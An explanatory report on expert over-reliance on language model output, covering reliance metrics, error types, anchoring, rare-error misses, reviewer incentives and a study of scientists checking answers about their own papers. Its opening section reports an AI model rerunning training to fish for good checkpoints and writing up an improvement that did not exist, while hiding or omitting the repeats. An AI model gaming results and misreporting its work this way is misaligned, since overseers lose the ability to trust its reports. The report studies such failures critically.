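# How domain experts over-rely on language model output, and whether structured evaluation helps them catch its errors

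## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance means accepting a language model's output when it is wrong. Professionals use language models to summarise research, answer technical questions and draft reports. The text reads fluently whether or not it is right. Domain experts, who have professional training and experience in the subject, sometimes accept wrong output too.

A case from machine learning shows how such an error can look to a specialist. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, but its write-up reported an improvement. The model had repeated near-identical training runs, and because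 scores vary by chance from run to run, enough repeats will make a useless method look good. The write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some of the metrics. Sol's write-up did not mention its own repeats.

Both documents gave a detailed mechanism and a score above the baseline, so a machine learning researcher who saw only the document could reasonably have believed it. Epoch's staff did not believe either one, but they also had the transcripts of the models' work, in which Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training).

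### The basic terms

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, as when a researcher takes Fable 5's improvement as real. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, as when someone throws out a sound result because a model produced it. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adds the condition that the person must be telling the two apart. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually be right, but is only complying with it.

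Reliance is also different from trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes reliance as an observable action and trust as an attitude. A physician may distrust a tool and follow it anyway because the waiting room is full. Asking people how much they trust a model therefore does not show how many of its errors they accept.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. A reader may also accept a wrong answer because they lack time or hold the same mistaken belief.

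### Kinds of error in model text

The simplest kind of error is a false statement, such as a summary that gives a drug's maximum dose as 40 milligrams when it is 20. A fabricated citation is similar. It refers to a work that does not exist, or its authors, title, venue or identifier are invented. A typical example would combine a real journal and two people who work in the field with an article that neither of them wrote. In both cases, the reader at least has something on the page to look up.

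An omission is anything the reader needed that the model left out. It gives the reader no claim to look up, and every sentence in the answer can still be true. Newer models do not always omit less. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a question-answering test within the firm's coding index because it left out key facts more often.

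A model can also answer a different question from the one the reader asked, and what it writes may be accurate for that other question. In an example from the launch note for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a user asks about "MCP", clearly meaning the Model Context Protocol, and the model searches for "Multi Client Persistence".

The last kind is the overstated result, where the text claims more than the underlying work supports. Besides reporting inflated scores, Epoch's two write-ups oversold their novelty. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' reasoning showed that the methods came from it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue on this point. This makes the overstatement hard to catch for a reviewer who checks a text sentence by sentence for falsehoods. Speculation presented as certainty also belongs here, though *Plausibility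 as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a separate error type.

These kinds overlap, and researchers sometimes divide them more finely. One list, covered later in the discussion of scientists checking answers about their own papers, has 20 types.

### Why average accuracy can hide over-reliance

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported how often people's final decisions were right. On its own, this is a poor measure of over-reliance because it rises with the model's accuracy even if people check nothing. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a reader who accepts every answer without reading it scores 95% and catches none of the five errors.

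Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that the same amount of reliance can lead to different levels of accuracy in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model is right on seven of ten recommendations, and a person accepts seven of the ten. If the person accepts the seven correct ones, every final decision is right. If the person rejects three correct recommendations and accepts all three wrong ones, only 40% of the decisions are right. The other possible results are 60% and 80%.

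Conversely, two aids can improve accuracy equally but differ in whether they help people catch errors, which matters more for judging aids to reviewers. The same paper describes two hypothetical aids that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept 30% of the model's recommendations, all of them correct. They catch every error but also reject more than half of the correct recommendations. With the second, people accept 90% of the recommendations and reject only correct ones, so they catch no errors.

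Something similar happens with real participants. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one type of data, tested whether explanations help people use the advice well. Overall appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But participants accepted most of the wrong advice either way, overriding it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. In dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that average accuracy rose even though physicians gave up some answers they had got right. It therefore reports the two reliance ratios defined below.

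### Four measures and a worked example

Two of the measures need only the reader's verdict on each output:

- Catch rate = wrong outputs that the reader marks as wrong ÷ all wrong outputs
- False alarm rate = correct outputs that the reader marks as wrong ÷ all correct outputs

The catch rate and the false alarm rate need to be interpreted together. A reader who marks everything as wrong has a catch rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, because they haven't distinguished errors from correct output.

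The other two come from Schemmer and colleagues and require the person to answer alone, then see the model's answer, then answer again.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was at first wrong and the model right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was at first right and the model wrong

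Higher is better for both. Now imagine a specialist who goes through 100 yes-or-no questions in this way. The numbers are invented.

| Specialist's first answer | Model's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52 | 3 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All | | 79 | 21 | 100 |

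Because there are only two possible answers, the specialist counts as rejecting the model's answer whenever their final answer differs from it. The model was wrong 20 times (the third and fourth rows), and the specialist rejected its answer in 6 + 1 = 7 of those cases, so the catch rate is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%. The model was right 80 times, and the specialist rejected its answer in 3 + 5 = 8 of those cases, so the false alarm rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. RAIR uses only the second row (20 ÷ 25 = 80%), and RSR uses only the third (6 ÷ 15 = 40%).

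The specialist's accuracy rose from 70% to 79% with the model's help, but that improvement doesn't show how often the specialist over-relied on it. The specialist accepted 13 of the model's 20 wrong answers, and in nine of those cases had the right answer before seeing the model's. The model alone would have scored 80%.

RAIR and RSR can also be combined into one ratio. *To Rely or Not to Rely? (2024)*, an older experiment that included law school admission questions, divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. For the specialist this gives 80% ÷ 60%, or about 1.3. A ratio of 1 would mean the person switched to right and wrong advice equally often, so 1.3 is low for an expert.

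Researchers disagree about how to treat the fourth row of the table, which covers four cases where the specialist was wrong, the model gave the same answer, and the error stood. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their ratios because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that confirms a mistake the person would have made anyway. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts all four as over-reliance. Both positions are defensible, but they measure different things. RSR isolates the harm that the advice did to people who were right before they saw it. The catch rate shows how many errors got past the reviewer, which is what the eventual user of the text cares about.

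The catch rate also matters more for long texts because of a practical problem. RAIR and RSR can only be computed from an initial answer, and someone who checks a two-page literature summary has not first written their own. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions also lack this first step, and that people who do take it may cling to their first guess. That would make RSR higher in the laboratory than in ordinary work.

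A more basic limit is that the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were lay people or crowd workers. The measures can easily be used with domain experts, but the percentages may not apply to them.

### How researchers know that an output is wrong

All four measures require knowing which outputs are wrong, and researchers have two common ways to ensure this. One is to insert errors into a text they believe to be sound, so that they know how many there are and where. This assumes that the planted errors resemble the ones models actually make, in kind and in subtlety. It also assumes that the text has no other errors. If a reader flags a genuine mistake that the researchers overlooked, the scoring counts it as a false alarm.

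The other way is to let the model make its own errors and mark its output against an answer key. The errors are then authentic, but the marking is reliable only if the key is correct and each question has one right answer. Keys do contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) had to revise ambiguous or erroneous questions when it updated its factual knowledge test in October. A key also suits multiple-choice questions much better than free text, because an omission can only count as an error if someone has listed in advance what the answer should contain.

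Another problem with natural errors is that a good model makes few of them. In the invented table, only 15 of the 100 decisions count towards RSR, so changing one decision would move it by almost seven points. Researchers can address this by including more cases where the model fails. Schemmer and colleagues did so in a 2023 experiment that used an older text classifier to spot fake hotel reviews. The classifier was right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong. This makes the ratios more precise, but it also exposes people to errors more than three times as often as normal use would, and the resulting catch rate may not hold where errors are rare.

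### Structured evaluation and unaided review

Unaided review, which is what most people do with a model's output, means reading and judging it without a checklist, rubric or prompt about what to look for. In structured evaluation, the reviewer works through criteria or steps fixed in advance, such as a checklist, a rubric (a scoring guide) or an error schema (an organised list of error types with definitions). An inventory turns an error schema into questions that the reviewer answers about every output. For example, an inventory with the question "How many runs lie behind each score?" would have made every reader of Epoch's write-ups check for repeated runs, which an unaided reader might not have thought to do.

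People who check an answer may still miss its errors. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators had rating scales and later checklists, but they still let well-formed wrong answers pass. They often confused criteria that the forms listed separately, such as correctness, relevance and groundedness (whether the evidence supports the answer), and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. Because the tasks and forms changed between rounds, the study cannot show whether the checklists helped or hurt.

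### Confident wrong answers in current models

Better models have not solved the problem. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported what it calls the hallucination rate for OpenAI's two newest models at their highest effort setting, which was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it does not know the answer to a factual question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The November figures come from a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

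The 59% figure is how often Astra guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would answer about 6% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy separately, as the proportion of all questions that a model answers correctly. Astra came second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so its guesses are mixed in with many correct answers. Errors can also occur on easier questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

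## Why careful readers miss errors in fluent text

A specialist who accepts a wrong answer often had the knowledge to reject it. Six explanations recur in research on people who work with machines, and several can apply to the same reader. They have different implications for which errors readers will miss and what would help. Two of them, the effort of checking and the rarity of errors, also underlie an argument that oversight takes more effort as models improve. Much of the evidence comes from lay people or from professionals who search images, so applying it to domain experts who read a model's text requires some inference.

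### Fluent prose as a sign of accuracy

People who write well about a subject and use its terms correctly have usually studied it, so readers learn to treat good prose as a sign of knowledge. This sign fails with language models because their training rewards text that sounds likely. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, cites earlier research in which people tended to judge text as true when it was easy to process.

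If fluency misleads experts, they should accept a false claim more often in polished prose than in clumsy prose, and notice a contradiction between two paragraphs more readily than an error that leaves the text smooth. Oliveira and colleagues offer some support, since the models' errors shifted over their three rounds from plain inaccuracies and unstable reasoning to distorted meanings beneath a coherent structure and plausible-looking citations. But the researchers did not show evaluators the same false claim in both polished and clumsy prose, so their results cannot separate the effect of fluency from other causes.

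### Seeing an answer first

A chemist wondering why a reaction gave a low yield might think of wet solvent, an old catalyst or a leak. But if the chemist first reads a model's answer that the solvent was wet, they will mostly ask whether wet solvent could have lowered the yield, and stop looking because it could. Psychologists call this anchoring, meaning that a person's final judgement stays close to the first answer they see. Anchoring should lead people to give up right answers they would have reached alone, and committing to an answer before seeing the model's should help. Trials of committing first are covered later in this report.

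Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people answered questions and could consult ChatGPT. Those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They therefore rejected about 20% of the wrong advice and about 7% of the correct advice, so they distinguished good advice from bad, but only slightly. The figures cover only the questions on which people consulted ChatGPT, which leaves out those who were sure enough not to ask. They also can't show whether participants narrowed their search for alternatives or never began one.

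Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Domain experts have more reason than most people to trust their own information, so anchoring on a model's answer may affect them most on questions where they have no firm view.

### A lower threshold for answering at all

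Someone who faces a hard question must decide both what the answer is and whether they know enough to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether a ready answer changes the second decision. They ran five experiments with 3,132 non-experts recruited online.

All participants were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that few texts mention, so that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. In Study 1a the model answered live. The later studies used answers recorded in advance, and in Study 4 these appeared without participants asking for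 them.

| Study | Participants | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
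| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they were right far less often. They were also more confident. In Study 2, without payment, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

A lower threshold for answering cannot explain all of this, because it would add guesses to the questions people had been leaving blank but would not remove right answers. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the advice must have displaced answers that some participants would have got right. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would copying the model. The participants also deferred more than people usually do to human advisers. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice.

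The payments were ten cents for a right answer, minus ten cents for a wrong one and nothing for declining. They helped a little. People asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but it did not do so significantly in any of the three studies. Most of the gap remained with payment, though, even though answering lost money on average. Under the payment rule, the average person in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

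Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants had to work that out for themselves, and anyone who usually finds chatbots right had some reason to trust this one. No one has tested whether mostly correct advice would cause as large a drop in how often people decline to answer. Domain experts seem most likely to show the effect at the edge of their competence, when a model's text moves into a neighbouring field and the honest response would be "I'd have to look that up".

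### Checking costs more than accepting

Accepting a paragraph takes seconds, while checking it against its sources can take an hour. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking a sensible reviewer would do. The model treats checking as a search with diminishing returns:

- Chance of finding an error that is there = 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is the minutes spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error
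- Error rate below which checking does not pay (q†) = κ ÷ (c − R), where c is the later cost of a missed error and R the cost of repairing one, both in minutes
- Best checking time = κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the share of drafts that contain an error and is above q†

In Lijo's illustration, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Checking saves time overall whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the best plan is to check each draft for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. If a more accurate model gets only 2% wrong, the best plan is to check for about four minutes, which catches 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. The more accurate model therefore saves time but does not improve the finished work, and the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors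 despite behaving sensibly.

Reviewers who trust the model too much do worse. If 10% of drafts are wrong but a reviewer believes only 1% are, the reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute and catches about 15% of the errors. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the total loss, including the effect of missed errors, is 33.5 minutes per draft greater than with the best plan.

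The assumptions about how fast people find errors were chosen for convenience, and Lijo's experiment tested an AI reviewer, not people. When the reviewer's instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when an AI prediction was confident. The effect of payment in the film experiments also fits this explanation, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

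The person who checks a model's output is often not the one harmed by a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. Having the option to use AI can't make the worker worse off, because they can decline it, but it could make their employer worse off.

Expertise should help where it makes checking quicker. A pharmacist may recognise a wrong dose at once, but even a well-trained machine learning researcher can't tell from a write-up how many times a model repeated a run. If experts miss errors mainly because checking takes time, they should mostly miss the ones that are slow to check, and rarely miss a fabricated citation, which takes a minute to look up.

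### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory result, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also appears in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the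 clinic. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the settings. But motivation is an unlikely explanation, because they missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real.

The main cause seems to be a change in what people are willing to report, not in what they can see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account with two thresholds, in which people who search for rare targets demand more evidence before they call something a target and may also give up sooner. Attention also matters, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in their study of 60 members of the public to mind wandering.

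It is uncertain how far this applies to reading. Several studies that Caruso and colleagues review found the effect only when participants were told whether they had been right. One of these tested novices and experts on identifying abnormal blood cells. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more and more borderline cases as targets. Reviewers of model text rarely get immediate feedback, so they might miss fewer errors than the laboratory figures suggest, or raise more false alarms. However, they are looking for a vague target, "an error somewhere in this text". In *How did I miss that?*, an image-search experiment, people missed 37.5% of loosely defined targets when these were the rarer kind, but only 5% of specific ones. An experiment on code with silent defects, covered later, is closer to checking a model's output.

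An invented example shows what the effect could do to the number of errors that get through.

| Scenario | Claims | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, 60% caught | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2% wrong, 30% caught | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 2% wrong, 30% caught, five times the volume | 5,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The more accurate model lets fewer errors through at the same level of use, but more once people use it five times as much. The errors missed then rise from 40 to 70, while the errors caught fall from 60 to 30. A reviewer would not notice the rise, because reviewers see only the errors they catch. Naito points out that institutions also respond to the errors they observe.

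The error rates, the catch rates and the fivefold volume are all assumptions. A 60% catch rate is plausible for untrained people, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. The 30% catch rate is pessimistic, because the hospital radiologists caught 70% of cancers at an even lower prevalence. At that rate, only 30 errors would get through in the last row. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, 40 would get through, the same as in the first row.

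The number of missed errors depends just as much on the volume of text. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. An 89% increase would raise the 14 missed errors to about 26, still fewer than 40. Better models can therefore lead to more undetected errors only if use grows very quickly or catch rates fall steeply.

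### What it costs to keep reviewers vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that careful oversight becomes more expensive as models improve, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that reviewers have to spend effort on output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply. An organisation might rationally respond by delaying a better model, dropping the human check or choosing a less reliable model that keeps people engaged.

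If a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final work is right, their effort affects the bonus only when the model has made an error. If errors fall from one task in ten to one in fifty, the bonus has to be five times as large to justify the same effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate schemes that pay only for observed accuracy also require payments that grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

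That result depends on how the employer pays. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a fraction of the tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the model fails, and the employer's cost stays finite. They support this with proofs and simulations, not a trial with people, and the scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise a planted error without checking. Evidence from image search is mixed. The title of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from a similar method, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cases inserted was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

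In this argument, attention is also something people supply for pay. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain it. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers in what they believed were real patients, which supports that claim. But pay may not be enough either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others helped people find rare ones, though prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in work with AI as largely unexplored.

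Another assumption is that errors are unpredictable. If reviewers know which tasks a model tends to fail, they can concentrate on those. The Wharton summary recommends models with predictable strengths and weaknesses for this reason. Higher accuracy also leaves fewer errors to find, so an employer may need less vigilance. In Lijo's illustration, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If a missed error cost ten times as much, that threshold would fall to about 0.08%. The paradox therefore matters most where errors are rare and very costly.

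### Supervising a machine erodes the skill to catch its failures

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that when a machine takes over the routine work of running an industrial plant or aircraft, the operator still has to watch it and step in when it fails. But skills decline without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An operator who has only watched for years may no longer be good at the job when the machine fails, which is when the job takes the most skill. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to supervise such systems were relying on skills from earlier manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

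Some of the problem exists from the first day. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, and someone who only monitors the plant doesn't build up that understanding. Similarly, a researcher who reviews a model's literature summary hasn't read the papers it left out, so they are badly placed to notice an omission.

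Bainbridge doubted that people could check a machine that did the job better than they did, and saw little hope in forcing them to pay attention. Operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were, and reviewers could fill in a checklist the same way. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The same objection applies to planting errors in a model's output, at least where reviewers can't tell them from the model's own. Bainbridge instead recommended regular practice, with operators taking manual control for a short period in each shift or using a simulator. For a researcher, the equivalent would be writing some of the summaries without a model.

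Not all of the evidence on watching for rare events applies to text. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not do this for more than about half an hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in such experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A paragraph also stays in view until the reader moves on.

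The evidence for skill loss comes from forty-year-old observations of control rooms and cockpits, not from measurements of experts who use language models. Skill loss also cannot explain the film experiments, where the effect appeared within six questions. To test for skill loss, researchers would have to follow experts for months or years, with some using a model throughout and others working without one, and compare how many planted errors each group caught at the start and at the end.

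## What scientists miss in answers about their own papers

Few people are better placed to judge an answer about a scientific paper than its author, who knows what the paper found and can tell when the answer leaves out something important. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to review a language model's answers about their own papers, first unaided and then with an inventory of questions about possible errors. Unaided, all ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted something they had written, but only one noticed false details in a citation, compared with eight when they used the inventory.

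The study is good evidence of which errors experienced scientists notice first, but weaker evidence that the inventory helped, because every scientist used it on a second look at the same answers.

### The system behind the answers

The answers came from a retrieval-augmented generation system, which searches documents for passages and has a language model answer from them. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier-generation model that Mistral released in December 2023.

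For each question, the system fetched the 12 sentences closest to it in meaning, added key phrases from them to the search, and repeated this until it had 60 sentences. The model received these sentences, each labelled with its paper and section. Its instructions were to answer only from them, cite them, and say when they did not contain the answer. It never received a whole paper, and it could not read figures.

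Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose a small open model because organisations with strict security rules can run one on their own computers, and because the researchers could inspect each step to see whether the search had missed the right passage or the model had misused it. They also corrected the text of the papers by hand so that garbled equations or merged columns would not look like model errors.

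### Building the schema

In the first phase, the researchers drew up their error schema. The team consisted of three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience, a specialist in language technology who acted as the model developer, and a researcher in human-computer interaction. Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, on aircraft noise and on ways to inspect materials without damaging them. Eleven drew on more than one paper. The two scientists then commented on every answer.

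The scientists and the developer separately labelled each comment with short codes for the errors it described. Of the 49 different codes, 20 were used by both, 14 only by the developer and 15 only by the scientists. The codes used only by the developer included wrong equations and information missed from tables. The scientists paid more attention to whether an error would mislead a reader, and also had codes for good qualities such as "thorough".

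One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The developer coded the answer as short on detail. The scientist also coded it as a chronological error, because it left out the first main test, which revealed most of what the engineers later improved. Martin-Boyle and colleagues use this case to argue that domain expertise makes error analysis more precise. But the developer was coding the scientists' comments, so the 49 codes are better evidence of how the two professions describe errors than of which would find more.

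Over three two-hour meetings, the team grouped the codes into seven categories. They dropped "misleading" because they saw it as a consequence of other errors. After the second phase, the finished schema had 20 error patterns.

### The reviews, unaided and with the inventory

The ten scientists in the second phase worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and came from fields such as materials science, autonomous systems and mechanical engineering. Three regularly used language models for scholarly work, four used them for general questions, and three rarely used them. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions, three about each paper and three about all of them together.

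The researchers generated the answers in advance. Each scientist read them for the first time in a two-hour session, thinking aloud and pointing out any shortcomings. In the second part of the session, the scientist applied the inventory, which included questions such as whether the tables mentioned in an answer exist. Martin-Boyle and colleagues say the inventory has 34 questions, but the printed version has 31. Three error types in their results have no printed question, which may explain the difference.

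The table gives the number of scientists, out of ten, who noted each type of error.

| Category | Error type | Unaided | With the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Completely incorrect | 6 | 0 |
| | Main idea right, details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| | Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| | Contradicts itself | 5 | 0 |
| | Mixes up references and their content | 4 | 0 |
| | Misreads tables, equations or figures | 3 | 0 |
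| | Contains invented material of any kind | 6 | 4 |
| | Includes irrelevant content | 8 | 1 |
| Invented material | Terms and acronyms | 1 | 0 |
| | Numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| | Equations and formulas | 2 | Not asked |
| | Technical content | 3 | Not asked |
| | Outside knowledge and literature | 3 | Not asked |
| | Page, section, table and figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| | Citation details | 1 | 8 |
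| Incomplete answer | Ignores a relevant section | 4 | 1 |
| | Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| | Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| | Incomplete definition | 6 | 1 |
| | Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| | Gaps in a timeline | 0 | 1 |
| | Lacks detail | 8 | 1 |
| | Fails to connect tables or figures with the text | 4 | 0 |
| Question interpretation | Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| | Answers a different question | 1 | 2 |
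| Synthesis | Fails to link information to the right paper | 2 | 1 |
| | Confuses the order of events | 0 | 0 |
| | Disjointed answer | 8 | 1 |
| | Attributes one paper's content to another | 3 | 2 |
| Formatting | Wordy or repetitive | 8 | 0 |
| | Wrong notation | 1 | 1 |
| | Poor wording or grammar | 5 | 0 |
| | Inconsistent referencing | 1 | 0 |
| System failure | Limits of the model | 4 | Not asked |
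| | Search missed the relevant text | 0 | Not asked |
| | Internal data leaked into the answer | 0 | Not asked |

The table has more than 20 rows because the schema divides partly incorrect answers, invented material and major omissions into narrower types. The inventory left out system failures, which are hard to identify without technical knowledge of language models. It also left out three types of invented material that the researchers added to the schema after these sessions.

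The right-hand column seems to count only scientists who had not already noted that type of error. No row adds up to more than ten, and the zero for misinterpretation makes little sense otherwise, since all ten scientists had already noted it. So the zero does not mean that the inventory made the scientists worse at noticing misinterpretations.

### Errors the authors recognised

Without help, at least eight of the ten scientists noted misinterpretations, wrong details, a missed main point and misunderstood questions. Someone who knows the paper can notice these errors just by reading the answer.

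One scientist asked about "BVI noise", the sound a helicopter makes when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. BVI stands for blade vortex interaction, but the system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed the wrong kind of sound source. A specialist would see the mistake in the first line, but the answer might look correct to anyone else because the explanation was consistent with the wrong expansion.

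Another scientist asked what a diffractive optic is. The system described an element that changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All four are real optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction, which the answer left out. When the scientist asked how manufacturers make these optics, the system described their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."

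Knowing the paper also helped the scientists notice omissions. One asked about the main limitations of a method for modelling large numbers of satellites. The answer made general points about how much computing the method needs but left out the main limitation, which is that the number of possible satellite combinations grows exponentially. The scientist noticed because they were expecting that point. Another participant worried that people who had not read a paper closely couldn't tell that an answer had left out an important section.

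Some smaller omissions still mattered. When asked how engineers had measured the performance of some microphones, the system correctly listed four types of measurement but left out the calibration frequency, the sound level and the test conditions. The team's scientists considered the answer misleading without these details.

### Why they missed false citations

In the first phase, the system frequently cited real references with the wrong journal, authors or digital identifier. It also cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. In the second phase, only one scientist noticed false citation details without help, and that was by chance, because the mistake was in their own name.

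The scientists compared the answers with their papers and were strict about numbers and equations. One wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them, and another combined easy and hard parts in the same question. But only one of the ten set out to check whether citations were correct.

References are quick to look up, so the effort of checking doesn't obviously explain why scientists missed false citation details. These errors were also pervasive in the first phase, so rarity doesn't explain it well either.

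Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know that models often invent citations, and that the sessions left little time to check them. The scientists had two hours to review 12 answers twice, which is ten minutes per answer across both reviews, and checking several references could take most of that. Some evidence supports the first explanation. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots for their own work, mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A few deliberately checked whether references were real because they had come across invented ones before.

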